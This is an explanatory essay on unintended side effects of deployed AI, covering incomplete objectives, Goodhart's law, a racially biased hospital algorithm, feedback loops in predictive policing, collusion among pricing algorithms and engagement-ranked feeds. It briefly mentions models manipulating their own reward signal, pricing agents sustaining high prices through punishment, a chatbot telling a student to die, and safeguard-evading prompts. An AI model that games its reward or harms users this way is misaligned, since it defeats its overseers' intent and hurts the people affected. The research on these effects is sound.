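# Unintended side effects of deployed AI systems, and how to monitor and regulate them without losing effectiveness

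## What counts as an unintended side effect of an AI system?

An AI system is software that turns data into predictions, recommendations, text or actions, usually after training on many examples. Companies and public bodies use such systems to order the posts in social media feeds, answer customers, plan shifts, advise judges and steer cars. Each system also changes things outside its purpose. These changes are side effects, like the dizziness caused by a drug prescribed to lower blood pressure.

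The term has a more exact meaning in AI research. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines negative side effects as the undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur on top of the intended ones when the agent operates in the open world. An agent here is a system that works out its own sequence of actions towards a goal. The paper's example is a carefully tested self-driving car that yields to pedestrians and obeys the traffic rules, but drives through a puddle without slowing down and soaks the people on the pavement. Nothing in the car has broken, but its model of the world contains no information that splashing people is bad, so driving fast through the puddle is the best choice if the aim is to minimise travel time.

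Describing the puddle case requires most of the subject's vocabulary. The *objective* is the quantity that developers build or train a system to raise or lower; for a household thermostat, it is the gap between the room temperature and the temperature set on the dial. When people care about something that is hard to measure, developers substitute a *proxy*, as a school does when it uses exam marks to measure learning. An *output* is what the system produces, and an *outcome* is what then happens to people or the environment. If a weather app forecasts rain and a family cancels its picnic, the forecast is the output and the cancelled picnic is the outcome. The *developer* builds the system and the *deployer* puts it to use. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gives the example of a customer-service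 chatbot that OpenAI builds for an insurance company. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and the insurer's customers are the users. An *externality* is a harm that falls on someone outside the transaction that causes it, such as the soaked pedestrian in the puddle case or neighbours kept awake by a late party.

### Gaps in the model

Saisubramanian and colleagues attribute side effects to missing knowledge. Engineers can't list every effect in advance, people use systems in different places from where their makers tested them, and human preferences are hard to write down and vary between cultures. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that came to light only after the product had reached homes in Asia.

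A side effect does not prove that the objective was bad. In Boston, self-driving cars with a rule against hitting obstacles stopped for seagulls that stood in the street and would not move. The rule was worth keeping, but the cars' software did not account for the fact that gulls fly off when a car edges forward. The engineers later added this information.

The same article classifies side effects by seven properties, including severity, reversibility (a broken vase can't be restored, but a marked wall can be repainted) and avoidability (if every road to the destination has puddles, the car can't make the trip without splashing someone). The most important property for detection is whether the side effect interferes with the task. A splash doesn't, because the passenger still arrives on time and the trip record shows no failure. Side effects of this kind are hard to identify at the design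 stage, and a deployer who checks only whether the system does its job will keep missing them. Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects*, a public repository, collects cases discovered in deployed systems.

This account fits robots best, but it also applies fairly well to other software. The developers of a feed or a scheduling tool choose which quantities it measures. Like the wet pedestrian, anything they leave out can be harmed without the system taking the harm into account.

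Raji and Dobbe (2024) argue in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* that the focus on an agent's actions is too narrow. Building a system has effects before it acts: poorly paid annotators label large amounts of sometimes graphic material, developers of facial recognition gather millions of faces, and training consumes computing power. The objection is a good one for energy use, since a count that began with the finished model would omit its training. The labour and privacy harms of data collection are real, but monitoring a system in use will not reveal them.

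### Malfunction, misuse, attack and design

Harm from AI has many causes besides side effects. Hoffmann derived six "mechanisms of harm" from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reported harms and near misses, then checked them against a random sample of 200 incidents.

| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | A case from Hoffmann's report |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system for a harmful purpose | Apps that make sexual images of people without their consent |
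| Misuse | A user turns the system to harm against the developer's intention | Users of the forum 4chan made hateful clips in imitations of celebrities' voices |
| Attack | Someone exploits a weakness in the system | Prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards |
| AI failure | The system errs, malfunctions, degrades or gives biased results | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculated home-care hours for more than 19% of beneficiaries |
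| Failure of human oversight | The people who should catch an error let it through | Software flagged 97% of recordings of an English test as suspicious; reviewers still declared over half of those tests invalid |
| Integration harm | A working system does harm in the setting where the deployer puts it | Starbucks' scheduling software gave workers unstable hours |

Of the six, integration harm fits the definition of a side effect most closely, and Hoffmann describes it in those words. The harm can occur far from the system itself. In 2016 the Chicago police began to use ShotSpotter, which detects gunfire by sound. An evaluation in 2024 found that it had led to about 70 dispatches a day, a twofold increase. Officers set off later for emergency calls from the public, reached the scene later and were less likely to make an arrest, all of which could happen even if every alert were accurate.

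In most cases, a rough test is whether the harm would still occur if the system met its specification exactly and everyone used it as the developer intended. If so, the harm is a side effect, unless the specification calls for it, in which case it is intended. If not, the cause is a malfunction, misuse or an attack.

Some cases are hard to classify with this test. Saisubramanian and colleagues exclude system failure from their subject, yet the vacuum cleaner in South Korea mistook hair for dust, which looks very like a perception failure. Crashes with driver-assistance technology are even harder to classify. The US road safety regulator found many in which the system passed control back to the driver less than one second before impact. Hoffmann classifies such crashes under human oversight. But people are bad at watching a machine they seldom have to correct, and if a driver's attention drifts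 because the system usually works, that inattention is already a side effect of the system, even before anything goes wrong.

Misuse can also be unintentional. A student who gives homework to a chatbot may learn less, and Hoffmann separates such cases from malicious misuse. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety, likewise counts harm as unintentional when users misuse a system without knowing it. This classification seems right, because if a developer can expect ordinary people to use a product in a certain way, that use is part of normal operation, even if the instructions advise against it.

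The line between integration harm and harm by design is the hardest to draw, because it depends on what people inside a company intended. Amazon's marketplace in India has been accused of rigging its search results to favour its own products, which would be harm by design. An audit of Amazon's search engine found that products with vaccine misinformation ranked above accurate ones, and Hoffmann treats this as integration harm. To an outsider, both cases look much the same, a ranking that hurts somebody. Hoffmann grants that intention is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle, and assumes that harm was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This assumption is practical, but it favours companies that keep their deliberations private.

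AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents in the random sample, more than any other mechanism. Side effects could still be a major problem, because the database misses many of them. It depends on journalism, which favours spectacular events, and Hoffmann suspects that it underrepresents integration harm. Hoffmann also leaves out energy consumption, the effect of overreliance on AI in education, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships, because these accumulate without any single event to report.

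### Unintended and unforeseen

An effect is intended if someone acts in order to bring it about, and foreseen if someone expects it. Effects are often foreseen but not intended. For example, the operator of a data centre, a building full of the computers that run AI systems, has to arrange an electricity supply in advance and knows roughly how much the building will use. This consumption is foreseen but unintended, because nobody builds a data centre in order to use electricity. The same is true of dizziness when a doctor prescribes a drug that they know causes it.

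Writing on AI often treats "unintended" and "unanticipated" as the same thing. Raji and Dobbe report that side effects are commonly described as unanticipated results of deployment, and they start from a definition of an accident that requires "harmful and unexpected results". This wording makes every side effect look like a gap in knowledge that more research could fill, and it obscures cases in which someone weighed the harm and went ahead. The definition from Saisubramanian and colleagues is better because it requires only that the effect be undesired and additional, although their article concentrates on effects that people discover after release.

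Many side effects go unpredicted even though somebody could have predicted them. For example, Starbucks used software that matched shifts to predicted store traffic. Workers' schedules changed constantly, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied dramatically, so they could not plan their finances or their lives outside work. Hoffmann thinks the company probably did not mean to cause hardship. A few conversations with store staff would probably have revealed the problem.

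### When the operator knows and carries on

Suppose complaints about the schedules reach head office and the software stays in place. Whether the hardship is still unintended is an old question in the philosophy of action. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, put a version of it to 78 people in a Manhattan park, using a short story. A vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he does not care at all about the environment and wants only the profit. The programme goes ahead and the harm follows. About half of the people read a version with "help" in place of "harm".

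Of those who read about harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read about help said he had not helped it intentionally. His state of mind was the same in both versions. Knobe repeated the experiment on 42 people with a story about a lieutenant who sends soldiers into, or out of, the line of fire, and found the same asymmetry (77% called the harm intentional, 70% said the help was not). On a scale from 0 to 6, people across both experiments assigned 4.8 points of blame for harm and only 1.4 points of praise for help. Knobe suggests that readiness to blame may lead people to use the word "intentional".

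These are small samples from one city, and Knobe says that ordinary language is not the final authority. Executives also seldom say, as the chairman does, that they do not care at all. Still, the results suggest that the public will give little weight to "we did not mean it" from an operator who knew about the side effect.

We can respect that judgement and still call an effect unintended if the operator's plan would succeed just as well without it. The car would arrive just as soon if the pedestrians stayed dry, and a data centre's owner would be happy to get the same work done with less power. The Starbucks case is less clear, because the software seems to have saved money by making hours fluctuate, even if the hardship served no one. Knowing about an unintended effect doesn't make it intended, but it does change the operator's responsibility. Once the operator knows, the harm continues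 because of a decision, and one can ask what stopping it would take and who agreed to bear it.

In Raji and Dobbe's view, those who control a system can knowingly set priorities that conflict with the well-being of less influential people, so an account that assumes a benevolent designer will misdescribe many real cases. They cite the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, which exposed subscribers' viewing records and led to a class action over privacy. Netflix then cancelled a planned second contest. US law protects video records unusually well, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have cancelled the contest without that protection. Screen addiction among young people carried less legal risk and, when they wrote, had made little difference to corporate decisions.

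### Who bears the effects

Saisubramanian and colleagues remark that a user may accept an unavoidable side effect after learning of it. That acceptance settles the matter only if the user is also the one who suffers the effect. If a car splashes pedestrians, for example, its passenger's acceptance is not enough, because the pedestrians had no say.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an "AI actor", an organisation that provides or deploys a system, from an "AI subject", which is whoever or whatever its use affects, from an individual to society or nature. It gives two examples from November 2024, both involving Google's parent company, Alphabet. The chatbot Gemini told a student to die, which harmed a user. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media outlets by 60–80%, which harmed organisations that had no part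 in designing the rankings and no practical way to leave them. Baristas scheduled by a tool that their employer bought are in a similar position, as are the Chicago residents who waited longer for the police. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) similarly lists effects on people who interact with a system or are merely exposed to its outputs, as well as effects on society and local ecosystems.

The distinction matters in practice because harm to users tends to bring the company complaints or lost customers, and an externality often does not. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed in US securities filings. The type of risk was missing from the company's filings both before and after the incident in 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, and in 78% of those that harmed society. The incidents include failures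 and misuse as well as side effects, and the study measured disclosures rather than costs, so a company may have borne a cost without disclosing it. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if companies mainly track the harms that cost them money.

Harm to the environment is the extreme case, because the harmed party cannot complain or switch to another provider. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and mention only 32 with "more-than-human subjects".

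## Why does optimising a stated goal cause harms that nobody chose?

Optimising a goal means searching for the actions that advance it most. AI systems owe much of their usefulness to this search, but it can also cause harm that no developer, deployer or user wanted. The harm has at least four sources. An objective may leave out something that people value. Developers may pick a poor proxy for what they want. A system may learn from data that its own earlier decisions shaped. Several systems may also push one another towards a result that none of their owners asked for. The source matters because a more capable system makes some of these harms worse, leaves others unchanged and removes a few.

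### What the objective leaves out

Suppose a call centre has 10 units of effort to divide between finishing more calls (x), which it measures, and taking care over each call (y), which it doesn't. The true value of the result is √x + √y, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. An even split is best, giving √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47. If the manager then installs software that maximises x alone, the software moves all the effort to x. This doubles x from 5 to 10 but lowers the true value to √10 + √0 ≈ 3.16, a loss of 29%.

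| Measured good (x) | Unmeasured good (y) | True value (√x + √y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If the call centre starts at the top of the table, with too little effort on x, the software raises true value at first. True value peaks at the even split and then falls, slowly and then very fast. Moving the last unit lowers it by 0.84, more than the previous four units combined. A manager who sees only x sees steady progress from the top of the table to the bottom.

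*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, a human gives a robot an objective to pursue. The state of the world consists of L attributes, each with a minimum value. The human's utility, meaning the true value of the state, is continuous and increases with every attribute. Raising any attribute uses up some of a limited resource, so only some combinations are possible. The robot's objective is also continuous and increasing, but it depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot raises its objective as far as the resource constraint allows.

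Under these assumptions, if the state of the world eventually settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above that value, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. This would increase the objective, so the state would not have settled.

Driving an attribute to its floor does not always reduce true value, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out. If the true value in the call centre were x + 0.1y, moving all the effort to x would raise it from 5.5 to 10. Their second theorem therefore covers the size of the damage. For any incomplete objective, any attribute missing from it, and any level of utility, however low, optimisation will in the long run bring utility down to that level or lower, provided that the missing attribute has a low enough floor.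 This guarantee holds if and only if, for every level of utility, the set of possible states that are at least that good is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns usually have this effect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, along with two technical conditions, it is enough if the utility gained per unit of resource falls towards zero as an attribute grows.

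In the call centre, y cannot fall below zero, so the loss stops at 3.16. Real attributes vary greatly in how far they can fall. There is a limit to how wet a pedestrian beside a puddle can get, but a worker's health or the state of a river can decline a very long way.

The assumption of complete optimisation is the most demanding. Real systems have limited time and computing power, and their owners switch them off or change their objectives. The assumption that every attribute competes for the same resource is also too strict for a system that starts out wasteful, because it can raise x by cutting waste without reducing y. The model therefore predicts that better optimisation is harmless, or even helpful, while waste remains, and that harm grows once further gains come at the expense of something the objective omits. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a content feed with four attributes,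 true value eventually drops below its starting point whichever two attributes the designers measure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their paper among several that discuss limiting optimisation as a way to reduce the risk.

### When a measure stands in for something else

Finished calls were valuable in themselves in the call centre, but often the measured quantity is only a proxy, as exam marks are for learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) opens with the popular version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

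*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, describes four mechanisms behind the law, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

- *Regressional*: the proxy matches the goal imperfectly. A basketball coach who drafts players by height alone will get tall players, but the tallest is probably not the best.
- *Extremal*: the relationship holds in the ordinary range and breaks down outside it. More water helps a houseplant over the range that most owners try, and kills it beyond that.
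- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal go together without the proxy causing the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a language model's answers. Long answers may be better on average because they contain more information, but training a model to write at greater length need not make its answers any better.
- *Adversarial*: somebody manipulates the proxy, as when a restaurant buys fake reviews.

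The last mechanism can also arise inside a system, when the model in training manipulates its own reward signal. For AI assistants, user ratings are one such signal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes its models as probably too weak to do this, and warns that its results might not carry over to stronger ones.

The damage a proxy does depends partly on its largest errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* uses a simple model, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the gap between them. Optimising means picking the option with the highest M. If the gaps follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), very large ones are so rare that Goodhart's law is weak, and a higher score still tends to mean a better option. If the gaps instead follow a power law, a distribution in which huge values are much more common, and its tail is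 thicker than the goal's, the highest scores come mostly from huge errors. Among those scores, M and G are negatively correlated, so a more thorough search for high scores finds worse options. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to gaps that depend on the goal. A developer who checks the proxy against ordinary cases may not be able to tell which situation applies, because the difference lies in rare cases that optimisation then selects.

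### A proxy in health care

The best-documented case of a bad proxy comes from American hospitals. Health systems run "care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of these algorithms using its inputs, objective and scores, along with records of what later happened to the patients. Outside researchers seldom get all this information.

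The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to give each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors for consideration. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney function than white patients with the same score.

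The software predicted how much a patient would cost in the following year, as its developers intended. Patients with the median score went on to cost similar amounts, $5,147 if they were Black and $4,995 if they were white. But American health care spends $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach, and that mistrust and doctors' bias also contribute. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understates how ill Black patients are.

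To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data that differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. In the highest-risk group, 14.1% of patients were Black when the algorithm predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. Predicting chronic conditions was slightly less effective at identifying expensive patients. The patients it selected accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for those selected by predicted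 total cost.

Doctors' judgement corrected very little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised the Black share to 29.2%.

The manufacturer checked the finding on its own national data, covering nearly 3.7 million patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients, according to the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new target for the algorithm, which combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. They judged success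 by how much the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell, according to a summary by the health policy foundation NIHCM.

The repair did not spread to the whole industry. In his testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) said that many of the biased algorithms were still in use. He also explained that the algorithms used costs because insurers record them routinely, whereas no dataset contains a variable called "future health needs".

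Unlike the harm in the call centre, this one doesn't grow without limit as the software improves. But greater accuracy doesn't remove it either, because a perfect forecast of spending would reproduce the whole gap between what hospitals spend on the two groups. To fix it, the developer has to change what the model predicts, rather than collect more data and train a better cost model.

### Predictions that change what they predict

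A proxy can be poor from the start, or the system's own decisions can distort data that were reasonable at first. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Suppose a bank's model predicts that people from one town will fail to repay their loans. The bank charges them more interest, the higher payments push more of them into default, and the next round of data confirms the forecast.

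The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model. Perdomo and colleagues found conditions under which repeated retraining converges on what they call a performatively stable model, whose predictions match the outcomes that follow when people act on them. A stable model need not be a good one. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) sets out the difference in symbols. Let θ be a model, let D(θ) be the data that arise once people act on θ, and let Risk(θ, D) be the model's average error on data D. Then:

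- A model θ* is *stable* if no other model has a lower Risk(θ, D(θ*)). It is the best available for the data that it brought about.
- A model is *optimal* if it has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)) of all. This comparison allows for the fact that a different model would have brought about different data.

A stable model never has a lower risk than the optimal one, and its risk can be much higher. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that look for stable models choose the one with the highest risk. The bank would notice nothing wrong, because its forecasts would keep coming true. Retraining has since become more refined, but *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, warns of potential bias and describes a method designed to protect underrepresented groups.

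### Where the police look for crime

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes software that decides each day which of two neighbourhoods one police officer will patrol. The goal is to give each neighbourhood a share of patrols equal to its share of crime. The paper models the software as an urn containing red balls for neighbourhood A and black balls for neighbourhood B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour to the urn. The mix of balls is the software's current estimate of where crime happens.

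The estimate goes wrong even though the officer in this model is fair and finds crime at its true rate. If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols is random, and its distribution depends only on how many balls of each colour were in the urn at the start, so the software never detects that the rates are equal. If the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, B ends up with all the patrols, although its fair share is 52%. This happens because officers can discover crime only where they patrol, so every visit to B makes further visits to B more likely, and crime in A eventually goes unrecorded.

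Ensign and colleagues repeated the patrol simulation with figures from Oakland, California. The district with the most recorded incidents had 609, and a randomly chosen district had 7. Estimated drug use differed far less, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, so a fair split based on drug use would have sent 61% of patrols to the first district. Over 1,000 simulated days, that district's share converged on 100%.

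Police also hear about crime from residents, whose reports do not depend on where officers have been. When Ensign and colleagues gave reports and discoveries equal weight, the error shrank but did not disappear. For the neighbourhoods with crime rates of 10% and 11%, their formula gives A 46.4% of the patrols, against a fair share of 47.6%. This is far milder than losing every patrol, but it assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate.

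The researchers also tested the prediction method of PredPol, a commercial program used by the Los Angeles police. In simulations of one year, its allocations of police varied widely from run to run and did not settle on the fair share. Filtering the incoming data, without changing the program, kept allocations around the fair share, though they were still noisy. If police go to one district 90% of the time, the filter discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and only 10% of those they discover in the other district.

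All of this evidence comes from models and simulations. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their filter might fail on real crime reports, which are noisy and skewed by area. Their model also assumes that patrols do not deter crime. The size of the effect in any real city is therefore uncertain, but the basic problem is common. Employers learn how well applicants perform only if they hire them, and courts learn whether prisoners reoffend only if they release them.

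Better optimisation does not prevent this kind of feedback loop. The harm depends mostly on how closely decisions follow the predictions and how much of the new data comes from those decisions. If crime rates differ between neighbourhoods, an officer who picked one at random each day would catch fewer criminals than one who always went where crime was highest, but would gather the data needed to work out the true rates.

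### When pricing programs meet

Unlike the harms described so far, some require at least two systems. Suppose two shops sell the same product and each uses software to set its price. Each program has a sensible objective, its own shop's profit, and measures it correctly. Customers may still pay more than they would in a competitive market.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this possibility by letting pricing programs compete in simulated markets. The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from charging each possible price in each situation, where a situation is the set of prices that all the firms charged in recent rounds. After each round, it updates the estimate for the price it just charged in that situation.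 The new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and the sum of the profit just earned and the discounted value of the next situation. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tries one at random.

Nobody instructed the programs to collude, and they could not communicate, but they settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. If one program undercut the other, the other punished it by charging low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. This kept prices high by making undercutting unprofitable. The effect weakened as the number of firms grew, but it was still substantial with three or four, and it persisted when the firms had different costs or demand was uncertain.

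The punishment matters because high prices can also result from error. An earlier simulation by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found high prices even among programs that had no memory of past rounds and so could not have punished each other. Calvano and colleagues suspect that those programs had failed to learn the best strategy. Software that ignores competitors when it estimates demand can make a similar error, because it underestimates how many customers a higher price will drive away. Better optimisation should remove high prices that come from errors, and firms have good reason to replace software that loses them money. But better optimisation would not remove high prices sustained by punishment, because each program is already responding well to the other, and it may help the programs reach those prices sooner.

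The main reason for caution about these results is that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning. A shop that changed its prices once an hour would take more than 11 years to complete 100,000 rounds, and one that changed them every minute would take about ten weeks. Calvano and colleagues note that prices began to rise long before the programs finished learning, but they leave the question of timing open. They chose Q-learning partly because it is simple and popular among computer scientists, and little is known about the software firms actually use.

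The field evidence that Calvano and colleagues cite is mostly about adoption. In a sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in 2015, more than a third of vendors had automated their pricing, and petrol stations have adopted similar software. Such programs therefore often meet in real markets, but these figures don't show that they raise prices there. Collusion is hard to detect from market outcomes, and firms seldom disclose how their pricing software works, although Calvano and colleagues think rich enough data might overcome the difficulty. Testing one program alone would not settle the question, because the punishment appears only when a rival responds.

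## What do engagement-driven feeds do to their users?

A social media feed is a list of posts that a ranking system chooses and orders for each user. Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted *engagement*, which means recorded activity such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent. Platforms want people to enjoy the feed and come back, but they cannot observe enjoyment, so they use engagement as a proxy, just as the hospital algorithm used spending as a proxy for illness. There is good evidence that engagement was a poor proxy for political posts on Twitter. The evidence is much weaker for the popular claim that feeds lead people into extremism.

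### How a ranking system orders posts

Users of Twitter, now called X, write about 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The platform's software removes clearly illegal material, picks a set of candidate posts, ranks them and inserts adverts.

To rank the candidate posts, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how the user would respond to each one. It might estimate the probability of a click or a reply and the number of minutes the user would watch. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and puts the post with the highest total at the top. In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and spending at least two minutes on a tweet (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction,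 and the amplification of divisive content on social media*).

Suppose a post's score is 10 × (probability of a click) + r × (probability of a reply) + (minutes watched), where r is the weight on replies. Here are three posts with made-up predictions:

| Post | Click | Reply | Minutes | Score if r = 10 | Score if r = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's wedding photos | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
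| A cooking video | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| A political insult | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 4.3 |

Raising the reply weight r from 10 to 30 moves the insult from last place to first, although the user is no more likely to reply to it. More accurate predictions would not change this, because engineers choose the weights. The formula also counts a furious reply as much as a friendly one. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that X has weighted predicted replies up to 27 times as heavily as predicted likes.

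Many platforms ask users what they want, through surveys and "show less" buttons. Milli and colleagues explain that these answers are harder to predict than clicks because they are rarer. Advertising gives companies another reason to favour engagement, because people who stay longer see more adverts.

### When people choose what they do not want

Even a company with no interest in advertising could misjudge what its users want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has eaten nearly all of it. The host can't tell from the amount eaten whether the guest loved the crisps or was hoping that someone would take them away.

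Their model splits each user into an impulsive self and a considered self, and counts only the considered self's satisfaction as the user's real interest. The user looks at one item after another:

- Each item that the considered self still wants is worth v on average. Looking at any item uses time that would be worth W elsewhere.
- After each item, the considered self wants another with probability q. Once it has had enough, later items are worth nothing to it.
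- Each item has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, which moves on to the next item before the considered self can object. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness".

The user sees 1/(1 − q) wanted items on average, followed by p/(1 − p) unwanted ones. This gives two formulas:

- Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- Satisfaction = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, the user wants ten items on average, gains 0.5 from each of them, and loses 1 from each unwanted item.

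| Moreishness (p) | Session length | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only the moreishness of its content (how strongly it makes users want to continue), the level that maximises session length leaves the user with no satisfaction. A platform that raised moreishness step by step would see engagement climb until the user suddenly quit.

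Longer sessions can also mean that users are more satisfied. Suppose the platform leaves p at 0 and instead finds posts that hold the considered self's interest for longer, so that q rises from 0.9 to about 0.93. The average session again lasts 14 items, but the user gets 7 units of satisfaction from it instead of the 1 in the table. The platform would record the same average session length in both cases.

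Moreishness is not always bad, since posts that hook people may also be better posts. If v = 1.5 + 0.4p, for example, satisfaction rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then starts to fall.

The model assumes that users correctly predict how much they will enjoy a visit, but people sometimes stay on an app much longer than they intended. It also assumes that the platform observes only the length of each session, while real companies record much more. The model shows how engagement and satisfaction can diverge, but measuring how far they do requires data from real feeds.

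### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli and colleagues collected such data in February 2023. They recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed together in random order. They judged which emotions each tweet's author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side.

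The engagement ranking picked angrier tweets than the chronological feed showed. According to an earlier version of the same article, 62% of the political tweets it picked expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Across all tweets, expressed anger was higher by 0.47 standard deviations, a measure of how much the chronological feeds varied from person to person. After reading the tweets the ranking picked, readers were also angrier themselves, by 0.27 standard deviations, and felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17.

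Participants wanted these political tweets less than the ones in the chronological feed, rating them 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so the company's measure of success was rising while people got political posts they wanted less. Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts this pattern for moreish content.

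Across all tweets, however, participants slightly preferred the engagement ranking, by 0.06 standard deviations, and its tweets made them a little happier as well as angrier. The audit therefore doesn't show that the ranking made Twitter worse overall, and its evidence against engagement ranking is strongest for political tweets.

The ranking also showed people more tweets from their political opponents, often the most hostile ones. Opponents' tweets made up 16% of the political tweets it chose, against 11% in the chronological feed, while the share from the participant's own side barely changed (50% against 48%). However, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found that, for far-left participants, the ranking raised the visibility of messages from like-minded accounts they already followed by 21.8%. That group had only 51 people, and the plausible range for the increase was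 5% to 43%.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each participant from the ten tweets (out of about 20) that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the participant's own side, and attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, attacks on the other side fell too. Such a change might reduce engagement somewhat, since The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people on X spent less time there when an experiment cleaned up their feeds.

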